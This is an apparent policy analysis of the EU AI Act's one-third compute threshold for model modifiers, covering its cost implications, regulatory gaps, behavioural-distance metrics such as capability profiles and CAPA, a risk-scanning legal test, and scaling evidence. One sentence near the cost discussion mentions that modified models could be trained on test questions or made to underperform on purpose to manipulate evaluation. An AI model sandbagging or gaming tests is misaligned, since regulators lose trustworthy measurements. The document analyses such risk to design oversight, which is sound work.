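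At the other end, a base model trained with 10^23 FLOP has a trigger of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures can be converted into cost using the annex's assumptions. The European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that, or about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. At the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler used, a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP.

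| Base model's compute | Trigger at one third | H100 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 19,000 | $34,000 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.1 million | $13 million |

A single server with eight chips could reach the lower trigger in a little over three months, while reaching the higher one would take 10,000 chips a month. The cost estimates here cover only the chips, and would be about 30% lower using Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. That figure implies that the chips run at roughly 70% of their peak speed. Whatever the price of compute, reaching the higher trigger costs 380 times as much as reaching the lower one. So a start-up could become a provider by spending $34,000 on further training, while a much richer company could spend $12 million without becoming one.

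The Commission replies that the smaller trigger comes with smaller costs, because the same modification takes less compute on a small model. Suppose the base model trained with 10^23 FLOP has 1 billion parameters. It would have been trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and the $34,000 would pay for 5.6 trillion more. The $13 million pays for 5.2 trillion tokens on Llama 3.1 405B, so the start-up could train on slightly more data before reaching its trigger.

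This reply works if a modifier starts with a fixed set of data and then chooses a base model, but less well if the modifier starts with a fixed budget. A company with $1 million can buy about 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.7 times the original compute of the annex's 1.7-billion-parameter model but under 3% of Llama 3.1 405B's. The company could avoid a provider's duties by choosing the larger model, so the relative threshold can discourage modifying small models after all. The reply also relies on the assumption that a given change takes about as much data on a large model as on a small one. The Commission treats this as typical but cites no experiments.

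A relative threshold is strict for small models and lenient for large ones, but the strictness matters less. The criterion covers modifications of general-purpose models, and the indicative threshold for those is now 10^23 FLOP, so the trigger will rarely be below 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, ten times the April figure. The European Commission raised the indicative threshold because several of the models it had earlier used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. A modifier just above the trigger has only the ordinary duties, limited to the modification. If the modifier releases the result as free, open-source software, it needs only a copyright policy and a training summary.

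The leniency affects the heaviest duties in the Act. Treating models equally regardless of size makes sense for documentation, but lawmakers created the systemic-risk duties to treat the most capable models differently. The Commission's reason for imposing these duties on modifiers is that the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk. Meta's ability to foresee what others will do with its model does not obviously grow in proportion to the compute it spent. If anything, a more capable base model gives modifiers more ways to produce something its developer did not expect. A rule could keep the share for ordinary duties and cap the systemic-risk trigger at a fixed number of FLOP.

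### The gap left by the running total

The April draft used a running total that added the base model's compute to the modification's. The Commission dropped this total from the July guidelines without explaining why.

Suppose a company adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but the added compute is 32% of the base model's compute. The April draft would have required the company to assess the modified model for systemic risk, whereas under the one-third criterion the company does not become a provider. The base model was below the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer probably never assessed it for systemic risk either.

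This gap is fairly narrow for a single modification. A modifier who uses at most one third of B can bring the total to at most 4/3 of B, which exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if B is above 7.5 × 10^24. The gap therefore covers base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the total cannot go much above 1.3 × 10^25.

With a smaller base model, anyone who takes the total past 10^25 FLOP has also exceeded one third of the base model's compute and become a provider. The guidelines have no explicit rule for how such a modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties, because their section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only base models already classified as posing that risk. The duties can still apply through the annex, which requires a developer who builds on existing weights to include the compute used to train them in the new model's cumulative total. For example, if Cursor used three times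 as much compute to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP as long as Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so Moonshot would have reached that figure after training on about 13 trillion tokens.

The gap is wider when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30% to the compute of the version they receive, a base model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP ends up at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP without any of them exceeding the one-third threshold. The Commission does not specify whether a later modifier should compare its compute with that of the first base model or the latest version. If the comparison were with the first base model, the second company would exceed the threshold, because its addition would be 39% of that model's compute.

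Leaving out the running total had the advantage of removing the April draft's abrupt jump in how much compute a modifier could add to base models just below and just above 10^25 FLOP. Under the July rule, the trigger is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on both sides of 10^25. But the omission also leaves some models above 10^25 FLOP with nobody clearly responsible for assessing them.

### What could still close the gap

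The Commission has several ways to deal with a model in this gap. Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could decide that a modification using 32% of the original model's compute significantly changed the model's systemic risk, and so treat the modifier as a provider. Under the annex, the base model's compute would then be included, and the total of 1.19 × 10^25 would trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities. This seems the most natural solution, but a modifier reading the guidelines would have little reason to expect it.

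The annex alone does not solve the problem. It puts the modified model above 10^25 FLOP, and the model's provider must then notify the European Commission. Under the criterion, however, the modifier is not a provider. The Commission counts later training as part of the base model's life only if the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, carries it out. The base developer can therefore reasonably say that it did not make the modified model.

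Orrick reads the guidelines differently, as implying that below the threshold the original provider stays responsible for compliance even if somebody else modified the model. On this reading, a developer that had published a model's weights could be responsible for modifications it didn't know about. Orrick sees an exception, based on the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, when the modifier markets the model under its own name. That would cover a company such as Cursor, which named its model Composer 2. But it would also make any company a provider if it fine-tuned a model on a few thousand conversations and renamed it, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change.

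The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. In its answers to questions about AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. Designation would therefore suit a case where a modifier used a modest amount of reinforcement learning to turn a chatbot into a capable agent. But the Commission can designate a model only after someone has noticed it, and because the duties still fall on a provider, the Commission would first have to decide who the provider is.

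The AI Office needs information to notice such models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. A modifier that has calculated a share of 32% has no reason to consider itself such a provider, and no duty to tell the Office about its model.

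### Five modifications under both rules

The following table applies the April draft and the July criterion to five modifications. It assumes that the modifiers know the base model's compute and place the modified models on the EU market, and that those models are still general-purpose. The 70-billion-parameter base model is a hypothetical one trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Modification | Compute added | Compute share | April draft | July guidelines |
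|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of financial documents on a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.07% | Ordinary duties | No duties |
| 5 trillion tokens on the annex's 2.5-billion-parameter model | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 42% | Ordinary duties | Ordinary duties |
| Further training of a base model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 32% | Ordinary and systemic-risk duties | No duties |
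| Further training of Llama 3.1 405B | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 32% | Ordinary and systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| Composer 2, on Robinson's figures | About three times the base model's compute | About 300% | Ordinary duties, plus systemic-risk duties if the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP | Ordinary duties, plus systemic-risk duties if the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP |

The July rule can be stricter than the April draft, but only in unusual cases, such as when the Commission has designated a base model as posing systemic risk although it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose such a model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a company used another 1.5 × 10^24 to modify it. Under the April draft, the company would have had only ordinary duties, because it used less than the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^24. Under the July guidelines, it would also have the systemic-risk duties, because it used 50% of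 the original model's compute.

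## The case for judging the change itself

A modified model is new in law when its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly, and neither compute threshold measures that change directly. In an example from *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a modifier becomes a provider when its training crosses the one-third threshold and also materially shifts the model's generality or raises concerns about systemic risk. If both conditions are necessary, somebody has to measure the change as well as the compute.

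EU law already judges changes to other products by their effect on risk. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), the Commission's handbook on product rules treats a modified product as new if the change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and alters the hazard or raises the level of risk. The AI Act has a similar test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A changed version of such a system can be compared with its intended purpose and the assessment on file, but general-purpose models have neither.

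Pacchiardi and colleagues propose using the base model as the baseline. An evaluator would test the base and modified models and measure how far their behaviour differs. The European Commission (2025) released the study in October, three months after the guidelines, but said the experts' work had informed the guidelines.

### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile is a list of scores, one for each broad kind of ability. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain how to produce one in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a companion study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They score models on four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

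A language model first uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability more than 16,000 test questions demand. The model under test then answers the questions. Its score for an ability is the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right, leaving out those that demand more than that level of some other ability. The 15 models' average scores across abilities range from 0.57 for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 5.33 for OpenAI's o1.

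To compare a modified model with its base, Pacchiardi and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two profiles, which gives the L1 distance:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If one modification raises all four scores by 0.25 and another raises only the reasoning score, by 1, the L1 distance is 1 in both cases. The alternative, the L∞ distance, counts only the largest change in any single score, so it is 0.25 for the broad modification and 1 for the narrow one.

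They prefer L1 because it counts changes to every ability and because successive changes add up. If one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.4 and a second then raises its comprehension score by 0.4, the L1 distance from the first base model is 0.8, while the L∞ distance is still 0.4. A regulator could therefore use L1 to track a model as several companies modify it, which the one-third criterion does not clearly allow. The sum is exact only if later changes do not reverse earlier ones.

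The L1 distance also ignores direction, so losing a level of ability counts as much as gaining one. If a company shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run, and the smaller model is worse at everything, it could still count as a new model even though it raises no new concerns.

### Comparing answers one by one

The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

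CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has n options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, then

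chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (n − 1)

The first part covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where they happen to make the same mistake. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative score means less than that.

Suppose a base model and its modified version each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly, and they give the same answer, right or wrong, to 90 of them. If each answer is treated as certain, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653, and CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. If the modified version also gets the same share right at every level of difficulty, its capability profile is unchanged.

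Now suppose another modified version gives the same answers as the base model except on the ten hardest reasoning questions, where it gets eight right instead of two. It agrees with the base model on 94 questions and its accuracy is 86%, which gives a CAPA of about 0.80. By this measure it is closer to the base model than the first version was, even though it is the one that gained a new ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the general point that a larger difference in answers does not imply a larger difference in capabilities, or the reverse.

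Some evidence suggests that CAPA measures something important. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade the answers of others, and the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and CAPA averaged 0.84, and a relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. But the study did not examine modifications, so its results do not indicate what CAPA score would separate a minor adjustment from a new model.

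A fixed cutoff would also be awkward because the probabilistic form of CAPA gives an uncertain model less than the maximum score when it is compared with an identical copy. For example, if a model always assigns 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three, its observed agreement with the copy and its chance agreement are both 0.52, so its CAPA is 0. A regulator would have to use the base model's score against itself as the reference point, or count only each model's top answer, which discards information.

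Another limitation is that Goel and colleagues designed CAPA for multiple-choice questions. They suggest an extension to other formats, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that Goel's group did not test it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats CAPA as undefined for questions with numerical answers. CAPA would also be hard to apply to a model like Composer 2, whose output is a long series of edits and commands.

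### Why profiles, and why no cutoff

Pacchiardi and colleagues see the choice between the two methods as a value judgement. Comparing answers suits a regulator who cares about narrow changes, since the evaluator can pick questions from the relevant field, while comparing profiles suits one who cares about broad changes. The researchers favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and covering that range question by question would take an impractical number of benchmarks. Profiles have also been good at predicting how models perform on unfamiliar kinds of task, and an evaluator could reuse the tests that determine whether a model is general-purpose.

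These are good reasons for detecting a change in generality. They are weaker for detecting a change in risk, because a model can keep the same abilities while becoming much more likely to use them harmfully. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding scores for a model's propensities, but leave the details to future work.

They set no threshold for either method. They think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so they leave the choice to policymakers. They would also want to know how many existing models would count as new under each possible threshold, but they did not have the data. Any threshold would also have to allow for noise, since the same model can give different answers when run twice.

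### Linking compute to behaviour

Testing every modified model would take a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies. These include the cost of the modification, the compute it uses, the amount and variety of its data, and its strength, measured for example by the number of parameters it updates. Each could be absolute or relative to a property of the base model, such as its size or original training cost. The researchers do not choose between absolute and relative measures, because they have no evidence on how well either predicts a change in behaviour.

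A single compute threshold is unlikely to work for every kind of modification, because some methods change a model more than others for the same compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues also stress that removing skills or knowledge is much easier than adding them, so the same number of FLOP could remove a lot or add only a little. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, can change a model's behaviour without any further training.

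They considered whether a provider could predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model, and cover that range of changes in its original compliance work. They know of no way to do this and doubt that one will appear soon. If they are right, the original provider may be no better able to predict the effects of a small modification than the effects of one above the Commission's one-third threshold.

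Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish the link by experiment, for one method of modification at a time:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification, such as compute or the number of training tokens.
2. Design experiments that vary these quantities systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several base models.
4. Measure the distance between the capability profiles of each base model and its modified versions.
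5. If the quantities predict this distance well enough, translate the chosen limit on behavioural change into a threshold for them.

The worked example is quantisation. Researchers would store models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and test how much their profiles change. GPT-2 is a poor choice because its scores are close to zero before quantisation, so it has little ability to lose.

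The same protocol, applied to fine-tuning, could help decide between absolute and relative thresholds. Researchers could take base models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and modify each with a range of compute. The relative threshold is the better proxy if the profiles move equally far at equal shares of the base model's training compute, and the absolute threshold is better if they move equally far at equal numbers of FLOP. The largest runs would be expensive, since a third of 10^25 FLOP costs about $3 million at a dollar per 10^18 FLOP, but runs with smaller shares would still be informative.

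Nobody appears to have published a run of the protocol. Burden and colleagues unintentionally came close, because their 15 models include four from Alibaba's Qwen family that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on outputs of its own R1 model. But Burden and colleagues did not report scores for the original Qwen models, so we cannot calculate how much the further training changed their scores.

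### Adding a risk check to a compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a legal test that does not require full measurements of behaviour. They reject treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless the modifier can show that its risks are materially unchanged. This would fit the AI Act's focus on risk, but they think it would overburden companies that only adapt other people's models. They also reject a compute threshold on its own, citing research in which a small amount of narrow fine-tuning made a model misbehave much more broadly.

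Their solution, the compute and consequence scanning test, combines a threshold with a simpler risk assessment:

1. The modifier compares its compute with the base model's. Above one third, it becomes a provider unless it has extensive evidence that the modification was not substantial.
2. Even below one third, the modifier considers who the modified model could affect and how it could fail. The method comes from engineering, where analysts rate each possible failure by its severity, its likelihood and how easily someone would detect it. If the scan reveals a major risk resulting from the modification, the modifier becomes a provider.
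3. The kind of risk determines the duties. A significant change in any risk relevant to the Act brings the ordinary duties, while the additional duties require a change in systemic risk.

Hacker and Holweg mistakenly attribute the one-third share to the April consultation, but the first step of their test fits the July guidelines. In their test, either step is enough to make the modifier a provider, whereas in CMS's example the modifier had both crossed the compute threshold and materially changed the model.

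Two of their cases show how the test works. Suppose two companies each modify a 70-billion-parameter model by training it on 10 million more tokens. The original developer used 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third trigger is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each modification uses 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or two millionths of that. One company uses well-curated industrial data, and its scan finds no major new risk, so it does not become a provider. The other uses posts from a forum full of hate speech, and its scan finds an obvious risk, so it becomes a provider despite the tiny amount of compute. It also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the change affects systemic risk.

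Hacker and Holweg argue that under a compute threshold alone, nobody would have to assess the hateful chatbot. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act.

The test is less predictable between these extremes. Hacker and Holweg think fine-tuning on news reports containing personal data would be a substantial modification, because the model might falsely accuse someone of a crime. By that standard, a newspaper that fine-tuned a model on its own archive could become a provider. They also expect reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback to count generally, unless testing shows that the risks have stayed the same. That would include many modifications far below the one-third compute threshold.

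They extend the test to changes that don't alter the weights. A company might become a provider by connecting a model to the files of a nuclear regulator, but it would not by connecting one to an ordinary corporate archive. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts or access to tools as modifying the model. Their approach seems better for a rule about new models, since the company with the nuclear files is still using the old model. The danger comes from the documents, and lawmakers could regulate access to those directly.

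### Cost, choice of tests and timing

The cost of testing matters because many modifiers are small. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that measuring behavioural change may be "moderately burdensome" without good proxies, but the computation is cheap. A 70-billion-parameter model that processes 1,000 tokens for each of 16,000 questions uses roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token. That is about half the compute of either fine-tuning run in the example above, and it costs a few dollars at the earlier price. Even if the chips ran at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, testing both the base model and the modified one would cost less than $50.

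Expertise is likely to cost far more. A small company may have nobody who can set up the tests properly or judge whether a risk is major. Hacker and Holweg would let small and medium-sized companies that mainly adapt existing models use a lighter procedure, with a consequence scan, established codes of conduct and template documents. This would reduce the paperwork, but the company would still have to make the hardest judgement itself. It also has a reason to find that the risk is small, and judging risk leaves much more room for interpretation than counting FLOP.

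The result also depends on which tests the evaluator uses, which is a serious problem for CAPA, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge. They expect profiles to depend less on the benchmarks, because an evaluator can replace one set of questions with another of known difficulty. But a profile still depends on which abilities it includes. Burden and colleagues chose their four from a list of 14 and left out planning and acting, so much of what Composer 2 learned from long programming sessions might not show up in their profile.

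Setting a threshold on these scores can also produce strange results. Burden and colleagues say that an average score of 4 would fit regulators' expectations of a competent general-purpose model. One of the modified Qwen models, with 14 billion parameters, would qualify with a score of 4.13, but Llama 3.1 405B (3.73) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.90) would not. A threshold for modifications would rest on the same scores. Modifiers could also manipulate the result by training on the test questions or making the model do badly on purpose, so the evaluator would have to keep some questions secret.

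The timing of the test is harder to fix, because a modifier can only measure a change in behaviour once the modified model exists. The modifier could test the model before release and take on a provider's duties then, which might be early enough for a risk assessment. That would be late for the copyright policy and the training summary, because both depend on how the modifier collected its data, and it may not have kept the records. A consequence scan can start earlier, since the modifier already knows its data and plans, but it will miss the unexpected side effects that led Hacker and Holweg to reject a pure compute threshold.

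The last step of Pacchiardi and colleagues' protocol turns a limit on behavioural change into a number that modifiers can calculate before training, so they would have warning. That number could well be an amount of compute, either absolute or relative. Unlike the Commission's one-third threshold, it would be based on measurements of modified models.

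## Does the cost of a given change grow with the size of the model?

An absolute threshold treats small and large base models alike if a given change takes about the same number of FLOP on each, while a relative threshold does so if the FLOP needed rise in proportion to the base model's training compute. The Commission assumed something close to proportional growth when it chose a relative threshold in July 2025. Experiments since 2021 support that assumption for some kinds of change and contradict it for others.

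### A simple model of the cost

Suppose that the number of added tokens T needed for a given gain depends on the number of parameters P in this way:

T = t × P^(−a)

Here t is a constant for the kind of change, and the exponent a describes how much less data a larger model needs. Each token takes about 6 × P operations, so the compute for the modification is

M = 6 × P × T = 6t × P^(1−a)

The table below illustrates how much the compute needed for a change depends on a. It assumes that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 10 billion tokens for some change, which takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and gives the compute needed for the same change at 70 billion parameters. This is only an illustration, since a may not be the same at every size or for every gain.

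| a | Tokens needed at 70 billion parameters | Compute | Compared with the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 70 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.2 billion | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | 8.4 times as much |
| 1 | 143 million | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | The same |
| 2 | 2 million | 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP | One seventieth |

If a is 0 and both models were originally trained on the same amount of data, the larger one also took 70 times as much compute to train, so a relative threshold treats the two alike. If a is 1, an absolute threshold treats them alike. If a is between 0 and 1, the threshold needs to rise with the base model's training compute, but less than proportionally. If a is above 1, a large model takes less compute to change than a small one, and even a fixed FLOP threshold is too lenient for the large model.

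### The effect of the original data

The argument for a relative threshold at a = 0 holds only if the original models were trained on the same amount of data. The Chinchilla ratio, a rule of thumb from 2022, is that a developer with a fixed compute budget should use about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters would then get 20 billion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters would get 1.4 trillion. Under the one-third criterion, a modifier could add about 6.7 billion tokens to the first model or 467 billion to the second without being covered. Someone who adds 10 billion tokens has a compute share of 50% on the small model and 0.7% on the large one. If this changes both models equally, there is no good reason for the rule to cover only the modifier of the small one.

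More generally, if developers use original data in proportion to P^b, the base model's compute B grows as P^(1+b), and the cost of a given change grows as

B^((1−a) ÷ (1+b))

With a = 0 and b = 1, as under the Chinchilla ratio, the exponent is one half, so the right threshold would rise with the square root of the base model's compute. Suppose a regulator kept the one-third threshold for a base model trained with 10^23 FLOP, which is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 380 times as much compute, so its threshold would be about 19 times higher, at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is 1.7% of its original compute, compared with the 33% that the Commission allows.

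The value of b depends on how developers scale model size and data, and recommendations have varied. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which advised increasing model size much faster than data, in proportions that imply a b of about 0.37. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the best ratio of parameters to data differs between studies because their datasets and training methods differ.

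Developers also train small models for far longer than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, because small models take less compute to run afterwards. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times what the ratio recommends. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion. Between these two models b is almost zero, so the one-third criterion allows nearly the same amount of data for modifying either one. The Chinchilla example therefore overstates the problem within a current family of models, although the amount of original training data still varies widely between developers.

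For one kind of modification, the relative threshold works whatever the value of b. The Chinchilla scaling law, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* describes it, splits a model's prediction error into a floor that no amount of compute can remove, a part due to limited parameters and a part due to limited data. Further training on the same kind of text reduces only the last part. If that part is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens, adding T tokens multiplies it by

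(1 + T ÷ D)^(−β)

For full training, T ÷ D is the compute share, so a given share reduces the data-related error by the same proportion at every model size. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold doesn't depend on model size either, because they derived it from a scaling law in which error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is total training compute. But that law assumes developers increase parameters and data together. A modifier normally keeps the number of parameters fixed, and so should gain less from the same increase in compute.

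### Reinforcement learning at different sizes

The widest recent comparison of sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 others. Because the models share an architecture, size was nearly the only difference between them. At each size the share of wrong answers fell as a power of the number of training problems:

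error = constant × (problems)^(−k)

The exponent k rises with size and then levels off. In one fit for models without prior instruction training, k = 0.135 ÷ (1 + 11.5 ÷ P), with P in billions. We can use this to estimate a. The table below starts from models that have all trained on the same number of problems, and shows how many more problems each needs to cut its errors by another 10%. The table assumes that solutions have similar lengths at every size.

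| Parameters | k | Extra problems, as a multiple of those already used | Compute, compared with the 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.051 | 6.9 | 1 |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 72 billion | 0.116 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

A tenfold increase in model size only roughly doubles the compute needed for this change. The implied a is about 0.85 between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and about 0.3 between 32 and 72 billion. A second fit by Tan and colleagues, which leaves out the largest model, gives about 1 and 0.4. So an absolute threshold would be nearly right for the smaller pair of models, and a relative one would be closer for the larger pair. These estimates come from fitted curves and depend on the size of the change. For a 20% cut in errors, the first fit gives about 1.5 and 0.5.

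The same data give a different answer if the change is defined differently. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve and estimate how many problems each model needs to achieve half of the improvement it is capable of. All five models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, need between roughly 3,600 and 5,900 problems, with no clear trend, which suggests a value of a near 0. But half of the possible improvement is a much larger gain for the 72-billion-parameter model than for the 3-billion-parameter one. Tan and colleagues regard parts of this fit as underdetermined, so it deserves less weight than their main results.

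They repeated the main experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found the same pattern, with smaller gains from extra data. They did not test models above 72 billion parameters or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Outside mathematics, the training barely changed scores in coding and science, and some of the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. The estimates of a therefore describe a narrow improvement and not a change in generality.

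*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found a larger advantage for size. It compared a dense model with 8 billion parameters to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion per token. Scout beat the smaller model's best mathematics result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Since Scout uses about twice as many parameters per token, it probably needed less than a tenth of the tokens. But the two base models came from different training runs, and the comparison is of the compute needed to reach the same score, so part of Scout's advantage may come from having started with a higher score.

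Their formula for progress during training also reveals a problem with the simple model. With R₀ the score at the start, R the score after compute C, and A the ceiling that the score approaches,

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^s)

where C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the score rises. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion model. For any score between the two ceilings, the smaller model cannot make the change at any price with this method, so no value of a describes the difference. For changes that both models can make, the useful comparison would be how C_mid grows with size. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws for model size to future work.

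*CoScale-RL* (2026), which covers a smaller range, reports that the benefit of collecting several solutions per training problem did not shrink as model size rose from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models therefore did not need more data for a similar gain, which suggests an a of at least about 0. However, the models came from two families, and the experiment did not measure the smallest sufficient amount of data.

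### Fine-tuning at different sizes

Recent studies of fine-tuning have measured models' final performance more than the compute needed for a given change. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which full fine-tuning added new knowledge to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The final error on held-out data was proportional to P^(−0.249), where P is the number of parameters, so the largest model's error was about half the smallest's. On tests that rephrased the material, the error was proportional to P^(−0.069), so the largest model's error was only about 17% lower. The experiment varied the model's size but not the amount of data, so it does not give a value for a.

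Springer and colleagues studied how the amount of data used in a model's original training affects the results of fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its original training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but more than 2% worse on several standard tests afterward. In smaller controlled experiments, the same fine-tuning settings damaged a model's general language ability more when its original training had been longer.

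Springer and colleagues found that heavily trained models are more fragile, at least as measured by forgetting. This weakens the argument that people who modify such models should be allowed more data because it changes them less. "Harder to fine-tune" in the paper's title refers to worse results, not a need for more compute, so the finding does not show that a given improvement takes more compute. They also did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had far fewer tokens per parameter, and they leave open whether longer training would produce it.

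The most useful older study for estimating a is by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They trained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, using the same original data at every size for each pair of languages, and fine-tuned them for translation and summarisation. Their results fit the formula

error = E + A ÷ (P^α × F^β)

where F is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is a floor and A is a constant. For full fine-tuning, they found these exponents:

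| Task | α (model size) | β (fine-tuning data) | α ÷ β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.087 | 2.8 |

The last column is the value of a if "a given gain" means reaching the same final error. Doubling the model's size reduces the data needed to between 9% and 19% of what it was. Each token takes twice as much compute, so the total compute falls to between 18% and 37% of what it was. By this standard, a given change takes less compute as models grow, so the thresholds should fall too, and neither does.

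But a larger model usually starts with a lower error, so it needs a smaller reduction to reach a given final error. If the gain is instead a proportional reduction in the error above the floor, P cancels. Going from 1 million to 2 million German translation examples removes about 10% of that error at every model size, which means a = 0. An equal absolute reduction would require more data on a larger model, because less error remains to remove. The same experiment therefore supports a value of a above 2, equal to 0, or below 0, depending on what a regulator means by "the same change". For a modification trigger, a proportional reduction is closer to the legal question of how much the model changed, while a fixed final error is closer to the question of how capable it became.

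Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of original training data, using saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. By their exponents, a base model trained on twice as many tokens needs about 40% as much fine-tuning data to reach the same final error. Under the one-third criterion, that doubling of tokens also doubles the compute a modifier can use before reaching the threshold. Their formula predicted some results at 16 billion parameters poorly, and they caution that it may not apply to more open-ended tasks.

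In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar advantage for large models. They trained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to perform as well without the earlier training. This "effective data transferred" was proportional to F^0.18 × P^0.38, so making the model ten times as large increased it about as much as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data. That corresponds to an a of about 2.1. The result holds only when code is scarce. With plentiful code, some of the smallest pre-trained models did worse than models trained on code alone. The larger model's advantage also again includes what it had learned before anyone modified it.

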